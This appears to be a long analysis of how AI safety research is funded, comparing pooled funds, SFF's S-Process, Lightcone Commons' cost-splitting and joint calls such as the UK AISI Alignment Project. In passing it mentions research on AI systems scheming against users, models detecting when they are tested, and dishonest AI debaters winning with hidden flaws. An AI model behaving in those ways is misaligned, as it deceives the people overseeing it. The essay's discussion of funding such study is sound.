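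Longview has tried both public and private funds. Its Emerging Challenges Fund was open to any donor and supported work that was "effective" and "legible". According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors contributed and the fund has granted over $3.5m since 2022. Longview is now closing it to concentrate on advising major donors. Its Frontier AI Fund is private, and Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the fund's first grant report to people looking to give more than $100,000. Longview has said that keeping such reports private lets it support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects".

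This reason is plausible, since a manager who must explain every unusual grant to thousands of strangers will probably make fewer of them. But other funders can't see which agendas Longview has covered, so they may pay for the same test or wrongly assume Longview has already done it. Longview could avoid much of this, without disclosing every decision, by publishing the topic and result of each test and keeping sensitive grantees anonymous.

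### One team, one set of beliefs

In the earlier example, five funders each had a 20% chance of rating an agenda highly enough to test it, which gave a 67% chance that at least one would. If three of them pool their money under one manager who also has a 20% chance, only three independent judgements remain, and the overall chance drops to 49%. To bring it back to 67%, the manager would need a 49% chance of backing the agenda.

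The lower cutoff may supply some of that. If an agenda's true chance of success is 15%, a selfish lone funder will test it only if they overestimate that chance as 20% or more, whereas the pool's manager needs an estimate of only 11%. So the pool needs less optimism to start testing, but it has fewer people who might be optimistic. Pooling will probably help agendas that most people think are slightly too risky and hurt those that only one funder in five believes in at all.

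LTFF's 2023 appeal to donors illustrates the danger. It described fictional grants, based on real applications, that the fund would make at different levels of fundraising. With $1m for six months, the fund would pay a machine learning researcher $120,000 to develop a new approach to interpretability. It would pay a computer scientist $85,000 to move into agent foundations only if it had roughly $7.5m. The computer scientist's previous grant had produced no substantial results, so the managers may have doubted the person rather than the agenda. But the fund's remit reserved no money for agent foundations, so the grant would have to wait until the managers had funded everything they ranked higher.

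There are also fewer separate opinions than funds. Lowe Lundin led AI grantmaking at Astralis before taking over the Transformative AI Fund, which LTFF's former lead, Caleb Parikh, now advises. Zhang sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and his staff profile there, *JueYan Zhang*, also lists him as a grantor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These people may disagree about a great deal, but an applicant turned down by one of them may meet the same person again at the next fund.

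Supporters of pooled funds usually reply that a pool can hire specialists and make small grants that its donors couldn't manage alone. The argument for small grants is good. LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600, and a donor making one such grant would bear nearly the full cost of finding the project, checking it and handling the paperwork. EA Funds points out that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. Small early grants sometimes lead to large programs. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers in each of several cohorts a year.

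The case for specialists is weaker. AISTOF and the Transformative AI Fund each have about one grantmaker, who can't be an expert in sparse coding, agent foundations and everything else an applicant might propose. Longview had six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026, so its staff can specialize more easily. A small fund could get some of the same benefit by giving outside experts a share of the budget to spend without the manager's approval. If the pool in the example let three people each decide independently whether to back an agenda, the chance that somebody tried it would return to 67%.

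### Coefficient Giving's change of approach

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving explained why it usually advised other AI safety donors on their own giving "rather than creating centralized pooled funds". The main reason was political. A right-of-centre policy group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones, but a central pool would give both groups the same funder. Coefficient also wanted separate advisers who could make bets it had missed.

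The political reason hardly applies to technical research, because a sparse autoencoder works equally well whoever paid for it. The worry about missed bets applies as much to technical work as to policy, and is the better argument against using a single pool for exploration.

In November 2025, Coefficient Giving turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It still offered custom lists of grants to donors who wanted to make their own decisions, and to donors in areas where it especially wanted a variety of funders. Each fund got its own page, featured grants, and a list of donors who agreed to be named (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

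The change made it easier for donors to give money to Coefficient's existing grantmakers, but it didn't add an independent set of judgements. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200m from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than double the 2024 figure. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March 2026 that it was backing a range of approaches to AI and had no single theory of how to make AI go well. So a large team can deliberately support approaches that its members disagree about, though the same team still decides which approaches to fund.

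Coefficient has also run a much narrower pool, for lead poisoning. A donor who had independently decided to work on the problem suggested a joint fund, and twelve partners committed more than $125m to it. The field had been getting $10–15m a year from philanthropy. The donors reserved money for one neglected problem and gave one team the job of spending it. They were expanding work that had already shown results, but donors could set up a similar pool for an untested AI safety agenda with far less money.

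### Which remits assign exploration

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", but its managers could fulfil that remit without ever funding an untested agenda. A new organisation can be early-stage and still work on the same agenda as many others. LTFF also left exploration to its managers' taste, as AISTOF and the Frontier AI Fund do now. That may work well with an adventurous manager, but other funders can't rely on it when deciding which agendas to leave to these funds.

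Astralis Foundation's Shared Horizons fund commits its managers to more. The job advertisement *AI Governance Fund Lead* makes one person responsible for the fund's strategy, with a primary focus on Europe and China and grants starting with exploratory ones of $50,000. The lead is also expected to build Astralis's own expertise and rely less on outside recommendations, which should add an independent judgement. Another funder can reasonably expect Astralis to look for gaps in those regions. But Astralis has committed only to an area, mostly in policy, and any particular research agenda within it could still go untested.

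Longview Philanthropy comes closest to assigning exploration with its work on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. A named grantmaker manages its fund for the subject. In its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, Longview judged that research on which features go with sentience, and whether AI systems have them, was at least ten times smaller than it should be. It asked for work on specific questions, such as what would give a conscious AI good or bad experiences, and expected typical grants of $50,000 to $2m. It didn't state the total budget, so outsiders can't judge whether it is large enough for a real test.

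Narrow funds also let donors who disagree with one agenda still support others. When Longview advertised its private funds in November 2025, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the digital minds fund, which they expected to pay for unfocused work. The digital minds fund's manager replied that they shared much of the same goal but differed over how to reach it. A donor who agreed with the commenter could give only to the Frontier AI Fund. With a general fund, that donor would have to trust the manager's split or give elsewhere.

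## Software that splits grants among funders and evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software that gives each of several evaluators some money to direct, whereas a pooled fund leaves the decisions to one team. An unusual project therefore needs to impress only one SFF evaluator. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, offers a similar process to any large donor who wants to join.

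### How the S-Process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, published by SFF, explains that the funders choose four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, for each round. For each project they might support, the evaluators draw a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, given how much the project already has. The curve slopes downwards because the first $100,000 might pay for a researcher and the tenth $100,000 for things the researcher could manage without.

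The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value letting each one direct another dollar. Over several meetings the evaluators argue and revise their curves, while the software simulates how the grants would change if a funder trusted one evaluator more and another less. The funders can still change the amounts at the end.

To convert the curves into grants, the evaluators in effect take turns, each giving to the project with the highest remaining value on their own curves. In 2021 each turn was worth $1,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times, describes this turn-taking in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026).

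The software doesn't need to compare one evaluator's numbers with another's, which helps unusual projects. Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each. Each loves a different $100,000 pilot that the other two consider worthless, and all three think an established team, which could use $300,000, is decent. For simplicity, suppose also that a project's value per dollar stays constant until it has all the money it can use.

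| Value per dollar | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Pilot 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Pilot 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Established team | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the evaluators take turns, each funds their favourite pilot, so all three go ahead and the team gets nothing. If a manager averaged the scores instead, the team would get the whole $300,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's averaging rule had the same bias.

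A weakness of the rule is that, with a dozen evaluators, someone will overrate almost any project, and the software doesn't distinguish a zero for a harmless but useless project from a zero for one that could do real damage. A mistaken grant to an agent foundations pilot would probably just waste some money, but one to a public campaign could do much more harm.

An evaluator's enthusiasm also counts only to the extent that the funders trust that evaluator. In 2021, the evaluator who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

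### The synthetic mean recommender

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also runs a simulated evaluator, which its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It works like the last column of the table and directs money of its own. It averages the curves of all the human evaluators, weighted so that each has equal influence, and therefore favours projects that many evaluators think are fairly good.

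The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $1.61m in 2025 grants, of which $1.56m came from the three evaluators in one of SFF's tracks. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, received $1.01m, nearly all from the same three evaluators. Neither received anything through the synthetic mean, which accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a technical research organisation.

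These figures are suggestive at best. SFF publishes amounts by track, so each of those large grants could have had one champion or three. A zero from the synthetic mean also doesn't prove that the other evaluators were unimpressed, because the champions may already have given the project all the money the others thought it could use.

Recommendations based on the synthetic mean rose from $3.58m in 2025, about 10% of the recommended total, to $10.40m in 2026, or 16%. This gave the average view more influence, although the amount based on human evaluators' own choices also grew, from about $31m to $53m.

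### How Lightcone Commons splits a bill

In Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators submit ranked lists called funding orders. An evaluator lists projects in order of priority, with the amount each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. A funder can list projects, evaluators or both. For example, a funder might put $50,000 towards a pilot it already knows about and let an evaluator allocate the rest.

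When two funders want to support the same project or evaluator, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $600,000 and wants project X to receive up to $100,000. Another has $300,000 and wants X to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000.

| | Funder with $600,000 | Funder with $300,000 |
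|---|---|---|
| Would give X if acting alone | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Share of the first $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Share of the next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Pays in total | $66,667 | $83,333 |
| Saves compared with acting alone | $33,333 | $66,667 |
| Has left for the rest of its list | $533,333 | $216,667 |

If the funders hadn't known about each other, X would have received $250,000, which is $100,000 more than either thought it could use well. Splitting the cost frees that $100,000 for the next items on their lists.

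Suppose the larger funder has $500,000 for an established lab next on its list, followed by a $200,000 sparse-coding pilot. The smaller funder has $150,000 for a training programme, followed by a salary for an agent foundations researcher. Acting alone, both would run out of money just before reaching the research. With the bill split, $33,333 reaches the pilot and $66,667 reaches the researcher. (If both had listed the researcher next, they would split that cost too and pass the savings further down.)

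However, the money would have gone to another popular lab if one had been next on either list. The $33,333 is also only a sixth of what the pilot needs. Unless other funders make up the difference, the grant is too small to test anything, and somebody has to notice that before the round closes.

Splitting the cost of a test can encourage more exploration when the test is slightly too expensive for any one funder. For example, the earlier agenda with a 15% chance of being good costs 0.55 per unit of time to test, but testing it is worth only 0.30 to a lone funder. If two funders with equal budgets split the cost, each pays 0.275 and still expects 0.30, because both learn the result. Even purely selfish funders should then keep paying until the probability falls to about 14%, where they would also stop if they decided jointly.

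For this to work, each funder has to believe that the test won't happen without it. Lightcone's closing procedure helps. Every funder has to approve the final allocation, and if one changes its budget or list, the others can change theirs in response. So if a funder drops out of a shared pilot, its partner can drop out too. Once the funders lock in their grants, they have two months to send the money, and Lightcone bars anyone who fails to do so from all future rounds. (Jaan Tallinn used a similar condition on a larger scale, when he offered $10m for the first round if other funders put in $10m.)

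### Leaving the popular projects to others

A funder can gain by leaving a popular project off its list. If the larger funder in the example drops X, the smaller one pays the full $150,000, and the larger funder has another $66,667 for its own priorities. If the smaller funder drops X instead, X gets only $100,000, but the smaller funder can give it the missing $50,000 outside the platform and still save $33,333. Ranking X so low that the funder runs out of money before reaching it has the same effect. If both funders drop X or rank it that low, X gets nothing.

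Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks their attempts would be too obvious to work. SFF's evaluators have agreed not to try, and have shut out people who do. His argument seems right about blatant cases, such as a funder that praises a lab all summer and then leaves it off its list. It is less convincing about an evaluator who quietly moves a lab from third place to ninth, because honest evaluators also change their minds.

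Untested agendas probably suffer less from this than popular projects do. A funder gains by dropping out only if someone else will still pay. That is likely for an established lab that several funders would each support on their own, so gaming there mostly changes who pays. Neither partner would fund the 15% pilot alone, so if one drops out, the pilot won't run. An evaluator who leaves the famous labs to others may even help exploration, because they have more money left for obscure projects.

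Evaluators also have a financial interest in being popular with funders, because they receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations. An evaluator who directs $5m earns $100,000. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), by an SFF evaluator, argues that evaluators who compete for a funder's trust will tell the funder what it wants to hear. Oliver Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons, replied that evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to avoid disagreeing in public.

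Habryka's point is a good reason to expect fewer bad grants, but whether it also leads to more unusual ones depends on the funders. An evaluator who backs an unusual agenda has to defend it to the funders who set the next round's budgets, and a cautious funder may prefer an evaluator who makes safer choices.

### Do visible rankings encourage imitation?

By default, all funders and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can see each evaluator's funding order. This lets a funder check whether anyone else will pay for a pilot. When funders have to guess, a project everyone likes can go unfunded. But the visibility also makes it easy for evaluators to copy each other, and an evaluator with hundreds of applications has good reason to look at what respected colleagues ranked highly.

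Lightcone named fifteen evaluators for its first round. If each independently had a 20% chance of backing a particular agenda, the chance that at least one would back it would be 96%. If they instead formed three groups whose members always agreed, that chance would be 49%.

Discussion changes evaluators' rankings at SFF. In 2021, several organisations that some evaluators wanted to fund got nothing after others argued that they were harmful. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by an evaluator in that year's round, describes a colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m. The colleague raised some of the curves after the critic objected, so the critic's view counted in two sets of curves. The critic thought the change corrected a mistake, but a commenter who may have been the colleague thought the original figures made more sense in context.

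The splitting rule gives evaluators some reason not to copy each other. If an evaluator backs a colleague's favourite pilot when it already has all the money it needs, the copier only pays part of what the colleague would have paid, and has less left for projects that nobody else has noticed. The colleague has more to spend on other things, and so should be glad to be copied.

Lightcone could reduce imitation with little effort by hiding the funding orders until every evaluator has submitted a first draft. Evaluators would still benefit from one another's criticism, and funders could see how much each evaluator had moved towards the group.

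Lightcone Commons should also make evaluators less alike by letting them stick to subjects they know, whereas SFF asks its evaluators to familiarise themselves with every application. Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside his main interests. A sparse-coding pilot would probably benefit more from one careful reading by a specialist than from twelve skims, provided the evaluators include such a specialist.

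Lightcone's staff give each application star ratings before the fifteen evaluators read it. This saves time, but a low rating could put all of them off an unusual proposal.

### From too much money to too many applications

After the 2021 round, in which SFF allocated $9.6m, Mowshowitz first described how the S-Process affects applicants. Any one evaluator, given the whole budget, would have returned a large part of it for lack of projects they wanted to support. So an applicant usually needed only one evaluator to think that funding them was better than doing nothing, and nobody had to be very excited about them.

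The curves also favored large requests. Evaluators set the value of a project's first dollar, the number of dollars it could use, and the shape of the curve between them, which was a straight line by default. Suppose two projects are equally good, their first dollar is worth 10, and an evaluator funds anything worth at least 5. A project that could use $1m gets $500,000, while one that could use $100,000 gets only $50,000, because each line falls to 5 halfway along. A researcher who honestly asked for just enough to run a small pilot could easily get half the money needed. Evaluators could avoid this by changing the shape of the curve, but only if they noticed the problem.

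In 2021 Mowshowitz also advised applicants to fit into a familiar cause area, know insiders, show a track record and avoid making anyone uncomfortable. Somebody starting an untested agenda will struggle with most of these. Evaluators therefore still tended to favour conventional work, even though the formula favoured champions.

By 2026, there was too little money to fund all the good projects. Mowshowitz would have been happy for his choices to receive far more than the round had available. A project that an evaluator finds merely acceptable is now likely to lose funding to one that somebody loves.

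Evaluators' time has also become scarce. SFF evaluators considered about 200 applications in 2026, compared with about 120 in 2025. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that SFF told them to expect about 30 hours of work. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150–200 applications and rating their interest in each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. They also had to form opinions on at least 50 applications. Spending all 30 hours on 50 applications would have allowed 36 minutes for each.

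Staff at Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, replied that the evaluators had divided up the applications for closer reading. Mowshowitz, who spent well over 30 hours, still thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. The critic judged the resulting grants to be moderately good, probably achieving more than half the value a better system could have got from the same budget.

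An unfamiliar agenda needs someone to argue for it more than it did in 2021, but that is now less likely to happen. An evaluator can recognise a well-known lab in 20 seconds but might need a day to work out whether a new definition of "agent" could lead to useful research.

Lightcone has tried to fix some of this. Its application has only four required sections, and a funding order lets an evaluator write "up to $100,000" instead of adjusting a curve. It also plans to let evaluators work continuously, updating last round's list instead of starting again. But the short form will attract more applications, and Lightcone's evaluators also have limited time.

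### What the 2026 rounds funded

SFF's main round recommended $63.13m across 115 grants, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10m and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03m. The total is more than double the top of the $14–28m range SFF forecast in its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, Tallinn and Moskovitz shared the cost of 70 grants in the same round, and Tallinn paid for the other 45 alone. If they had valued every shared project equally and split the bills by budget, Tallinn would have paid about 54% of each. The actual shares are often lopsided. Moskovitz is giving $3,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, while Tallinn has committed over $1m, including a pledge to match other donations. For Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users, Tallinn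 is paying $9,000 and Moskovitz $306,000. The funders probably trusted different evaluators or changed some amounts by hand.

The funders supported some unusual projects, giving $30,000 to a conference on applied category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and $27,000 to a project that depicts aligned AI in books. The Agent Foundations Field Network received $203,000 for technical research, after $165,000 in 2025. Its grants are small next to $63m, but they supported a neglected agenda for two rounds in a row.

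The round also had problems that matter for champions. Manifund reports that SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays, and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators recommended. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. In October SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for an independent researcher because of public statements it found objectionable.

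SFC had sought outside advice on some of the disputed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC asked nine organisations to review 30–35 proposed grants and give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on each. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, then said this was a miscommunication and the opinions were only advice. SFC itself decides whether to facilitate a grant. Four of the nine organisations have agreed to be named, and three of those received grants in the same round. A newcomer could reasonably worry about being judged by established competitors, though the overlap doesn't show that anyone acted improperly.

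So one evaluator's support is no longer always enough to get a grant through SFF. This is less of a risk for a technical pilot than for an advocacy group, given SFC's reasons for objecting. In Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators cannot block one another's grants. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment through its own legal entities, but the funder can then pay the project directly.

Lightcone originally expected its first round to distribute $15–25m, then raised its forecast to about $45m. According to Lightcone Commons, it has decided the round's grants and published a report on them. One grant gives $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a prediction market company whose work is not closely related to technical safety research.

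### A champion is not an assignment

Evaluators choose mostly among projects from people who applied. If nobody proposes a good test of an agenda, even an evaluator who strongly supports the agenda has nothing to rank. Lightcone lets evaluators recommend people who didn't apply, but finding a researcher and persuading them to start something new can take weeks. A commenter on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* who recruits researchers this way in reproductive genetics said the effort was hard to justify when no funder had promised to support the topic up to a stated amount.

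The evaluators can't make that promise, because they don't know how much money they will direct until the funders settle their budgets at the end of the round. Another funder therefore can't safely leave an agenda to them. In July it couldn't have counted on anybody paying for a test, although it could see in October that somebody had.

No one has to make sure the test gets done, either. An SFF evaluator works on one round and then goes back to another job. SFC points out that three to six evaluators typically return each year, and that its permanent staff and the 30–40 people who make its faster early grants also remember past applicants. But none of these people has to find out whether last year's pilot worked, or tell other funders if it failed.

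A lone champion makes it more likely that somebody tries an odd idea, which is more than most pooled funds can offer. But which ideas get tried still depends on who applies and who happens to be evaluating, so having champions doesn't amount to assigned exploration.

Lightcone doesn't plan to run rounds for particular topics, because it thinks they would be too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. But funders can bring their own topics to the platform. People can already apply through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* option, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, and their applications also enter the standard round.

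The Corrigibility Research Fund goes further towards assigning responsibility for an agenda. Lightcone's parent organisation set it up to award at least $200,000 in 2026 for research on getting AI systems to accept correction, and put Max Harms in charge, so other funders have someone to ask about the results. In its first round, which Harms ran by email, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The average grant was $16,500, which may be too little to test much. The fund is moving its second round to Lightcone Commons, where other funders who like the same proposals could share the cost of larger grants.

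## Joint calls for proposals

The evaluators at SFF and Lightcone Commons mostly choose among the applications they receive. In a joint call for proposals, several funders publish one invitation to apply, usually with a list of questions they want researchers to work on. This lets them name a neglected agenda before anyone has offered to pursue it. The agenda still gets funded only if someone applies and the funders choose that application over others on more familiar topics.

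The main example is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched it in July 2025. The project's first round gave about £27m to 60 projects.

### From a list of topics to a signed grant

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, written by AISI's researchers, sets out eleven research areas. The researchers said they had deliberately focused on areas they thought the field "currently underrates". They sorted the questions by academic discipline so that an economist, for example, could find the economics questions without first learning how AI safety researchers divide up their field. AISI hoped to attract people who had never considered working on AI safety.

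Some of the topics are very specific. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* said that nobody had tested a new version of debate in practice, and suggested trying it with human participants. Debate is a proposed way to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors, in which two copies of the AI argue and a person judges which is right. A dishonest debater can sometimes win with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find, and the new version is meant to prevent this. An outsider could easily check later whether anyone had run that test. Other topics are much looser, such as a request for ideas from behavioural economics "or elsewhere" about how powerful AIs might behave.

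The list also reflects its authors' interests. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that some areas got more detail largely because AISI's researchers or their collaborators had worked on them. AISI's alignment team relies heavily on theory, and it said in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that it aimed to fund theory as well as conduct it. Seven outside advisers help guide the project's focus, but a partner that joins the call mostly accepts AISI's view of what the field underrates.

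Sixteen organisations back the project, counting AISI itself. They include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. They contribute in different ways:

- OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. In OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company said that its money would not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted.
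- CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1m. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, it supports four projects, all in Canada, with $165,000 each for one year and possibly a second.
- Amazon and Anthropic offered computing, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), put the computing on offer at up to £5m.
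- Private investors can buy stakes in companies that apply.

OpenAI added to a budget that somebody else allocates, as donors to a pooled fund do, while CIFAR is paying for particular projects. This difference matters for exploration. If every partner paid only for particular projects and weighed only its own return, they could all read the same promising application and all turn it down, as lone funders would with the 15% agenda in the earlier example. Partners can avoid this by sharing the cost of projects as well as the applications.

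UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages of review. Applicants first sent a short form, with 500 words for the problem and their solution. AISI's "research sponsors" judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether someone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the funding decisions.

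Some features of this process disadvantage unusual agendas. The timetable allowed one week for the first stage, which eliminated about 87% of the applications. Proposals also had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so an agent foundations proposal could be the most original one submitted and still fail on actionability. At SFF, one enthusiastic evaluator can often get such a project funded, but AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". That makes the decision fairer, but it excludes the person who probably understood the proposal best.

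The partner that pays for a project signs the grant agreement with the researcher's institution. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes AISI's agreement as non-negotiable, while other funders may set different terms. Each partner may also score applications by its own criteria, and only some will fund companies. The published rules don't let one partner block a grant that another wants to make, though AISI and the partners can remove applicants who fail background checks. A partner's main power is to withhold its own money, so a proposal that one partner finds too strange may still get funding from another, though no partner has to fund it.

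### Whether the underrated areas received money

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards in February 2026. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was about £450,000.

AISI, CIFAR and several universities have described some of the awards individually, and many of these match the published topics.

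| Area | What AISI asked for | Projects that won grants |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and game theory | Ways to get honest information from an AI with its own aims, and rules that still work if it has options nobody foresaw | Incentives and rules for deployed AI systems (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues); robustness and trust in dealings between people and AI (Smolin and Dworczak); game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AIs (Jin) |
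| Learning theory | How the training process shapes what a model does in new situations | More predictable training methods (Silverstein and Ganguli); a mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned AI (Van Roy) |
| Cognitive science | How to correct for the mistakes of people who rate AI outputs, and tests of oversight methods on people | Closest match: what data an AI needs to reflect honest human preferences (Duchi, Johari and Van Roy) |

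The economics awards are the clearest success. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cited Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on information design, the study of how people choose what to reveal, and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. Bergemann and Morris then won a grant to apply these tools to AI. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced another award to economists.

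The evidence on theory is also good. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the aim as turning the factors that shape learning into "levers of control", which closely matches Silverstein and Ganguli's project. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Van Roy's model and the work on preferences. The evidence is weaker for cognitive science, which AISI includes among the fields it funded. The preferences project is led by a statistician and electrical engineer and may involve little psychology.

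Not all the money went to neglected areas. AISI's list included interpretability, which already had many researchers. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* reports a two-year grant for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Many AI safety researchers were already interested in this question.

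AISI could also fund only a fraction of the specific problems it listed. The economics page gives 14 examples, and the parts of the cognitive science page on human error and on testing oversight methods give 12. If the other areas are similar, the list contains well over 100 problems, and AISI made 60 grants. None of the awards in the table is for the human test of the new version of debate, though an award outside the table might be.

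The call got money to neglected disciplines, but most of the individual problems were not funded in this round. Partners who joined after the launch deserve some of the credit. AISI launched the call with £15m, and new backing added £12m before the awards. At the average grant size, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 of the 60 projects. The later partners' money could support exploration because AISI had already steered applications towards areas it thought the field underrated.

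The Alignment Project launched with about $20m, which was also a large sum for this kind of research. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

### The missing second round

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

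This matters more for exploratory projects than for established teams. AISI expected most projects to last 6–24 months, with one year as the default, and recommended only four to six months for those it funded directly. Many of the first projects will therefore finish in 2027. If one of them shows that an agenda works, the next stage will need funding. CIFAR may extend its four grants, and AISI has said that extra money may be available for existing projects but hasn't guaranteed it, so other funders can't safely count on either.

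The delay also hurts unsuccessful applicants. AISI told them they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round, but it gave no individual feedback to those who missed the shortlist. A newcomer with an unusual idea may not know whether AISI disliked the idea or the way it was described, and can't yet reapply to find out.

### A joint call on groups of AIs, and AI Forge

In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA (a British government agency that funds ambitious research) announced a narrower call on the safety of AI agents that interact with one another. These agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as buying something or negotiating a contract. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that most safety tests examine one model at a time, although large groups of agents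 may behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one alone.

Papers by three of the partners shaped the list of topics. Google DeepMind had written about very capable systems emerging from networks of weaker ones, ARIA about secure agreements between agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation about collusion and conflict. The call covers four areas: realistic test environments, the science of how groups of agents behave, systems for identity and reputation, and methods of oversight. The partners therefore contributed more to the choice of topics than most of AISI's partners seem to have.

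The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory research, pilots and focused technical studies, and grants of $300,000 to $1m for more ambitious projects. Separating the two tiers is sensible because reviewers needn't hold a pilot to the standard of a full programme. But the partners haven't said how they will divide the money between the tiers. The maximum total of $10m would cover 33 grants of $300,000 or ten of $1m.

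Reviewers also consider "philanthropic fit", meaning whether a market or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This criterion should help the partners avoid paying for work that would happen anyway, and other calls could easily copy it.

Schmidt Sciences runs the process, but whoever funds a project can add conditions. Schmidt limits overheads to 10% of its grants and usually funds long projects one year at a time, depending on progress. Annual renewal makes it easier to stop a failed project, but a slow one could also lose its funding too early.

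The foundation ran two other AI safety calls in 2026, on interpretability and on the science of trustworthy AI. *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* includes an objective close to agent foundations, which is to find out when "goal" is the right concept for predicting what an AI will do. A neglected agenda can therefore benefit from a call that doesn't name it. Schmidt's earlier safety programme had awarded more than $10m to 27 projects. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from any of the three 2026 calls by 1 November, although it had planned to decide on two of them by the end of the summer.

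DARPA, which funds research for the US military, runs the AI Forge call with the National Science Foundation, and the US government's AI standards centre is also involved. The call covers interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (showing that a system is safe enough to rely on). These fields are so broad that AI Forge could spend all its money without funding any neglected agenda. But its grants are large enough to test an agenda seriously, and it may reach university researchers who don't follow AI safety philanthropy.

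| Call | Who can apply | Typical grant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere | £50,000–£1m, usually for 6–24 months | Closed, with no second round expected in 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety | Universities and nonprofits anywhere | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1m, for 1–2 years | Closed in August; no awards announced by 1 November |
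| AI Forge | US universities | About $1.5m for one year | Second cycle's abstracts due 6 November |
| Project Tailwind (Coefficient Giving alone) | Founders of new organisations | $200,000 to more than $200m, in stages | Open, with no deadline |

### What several backers add

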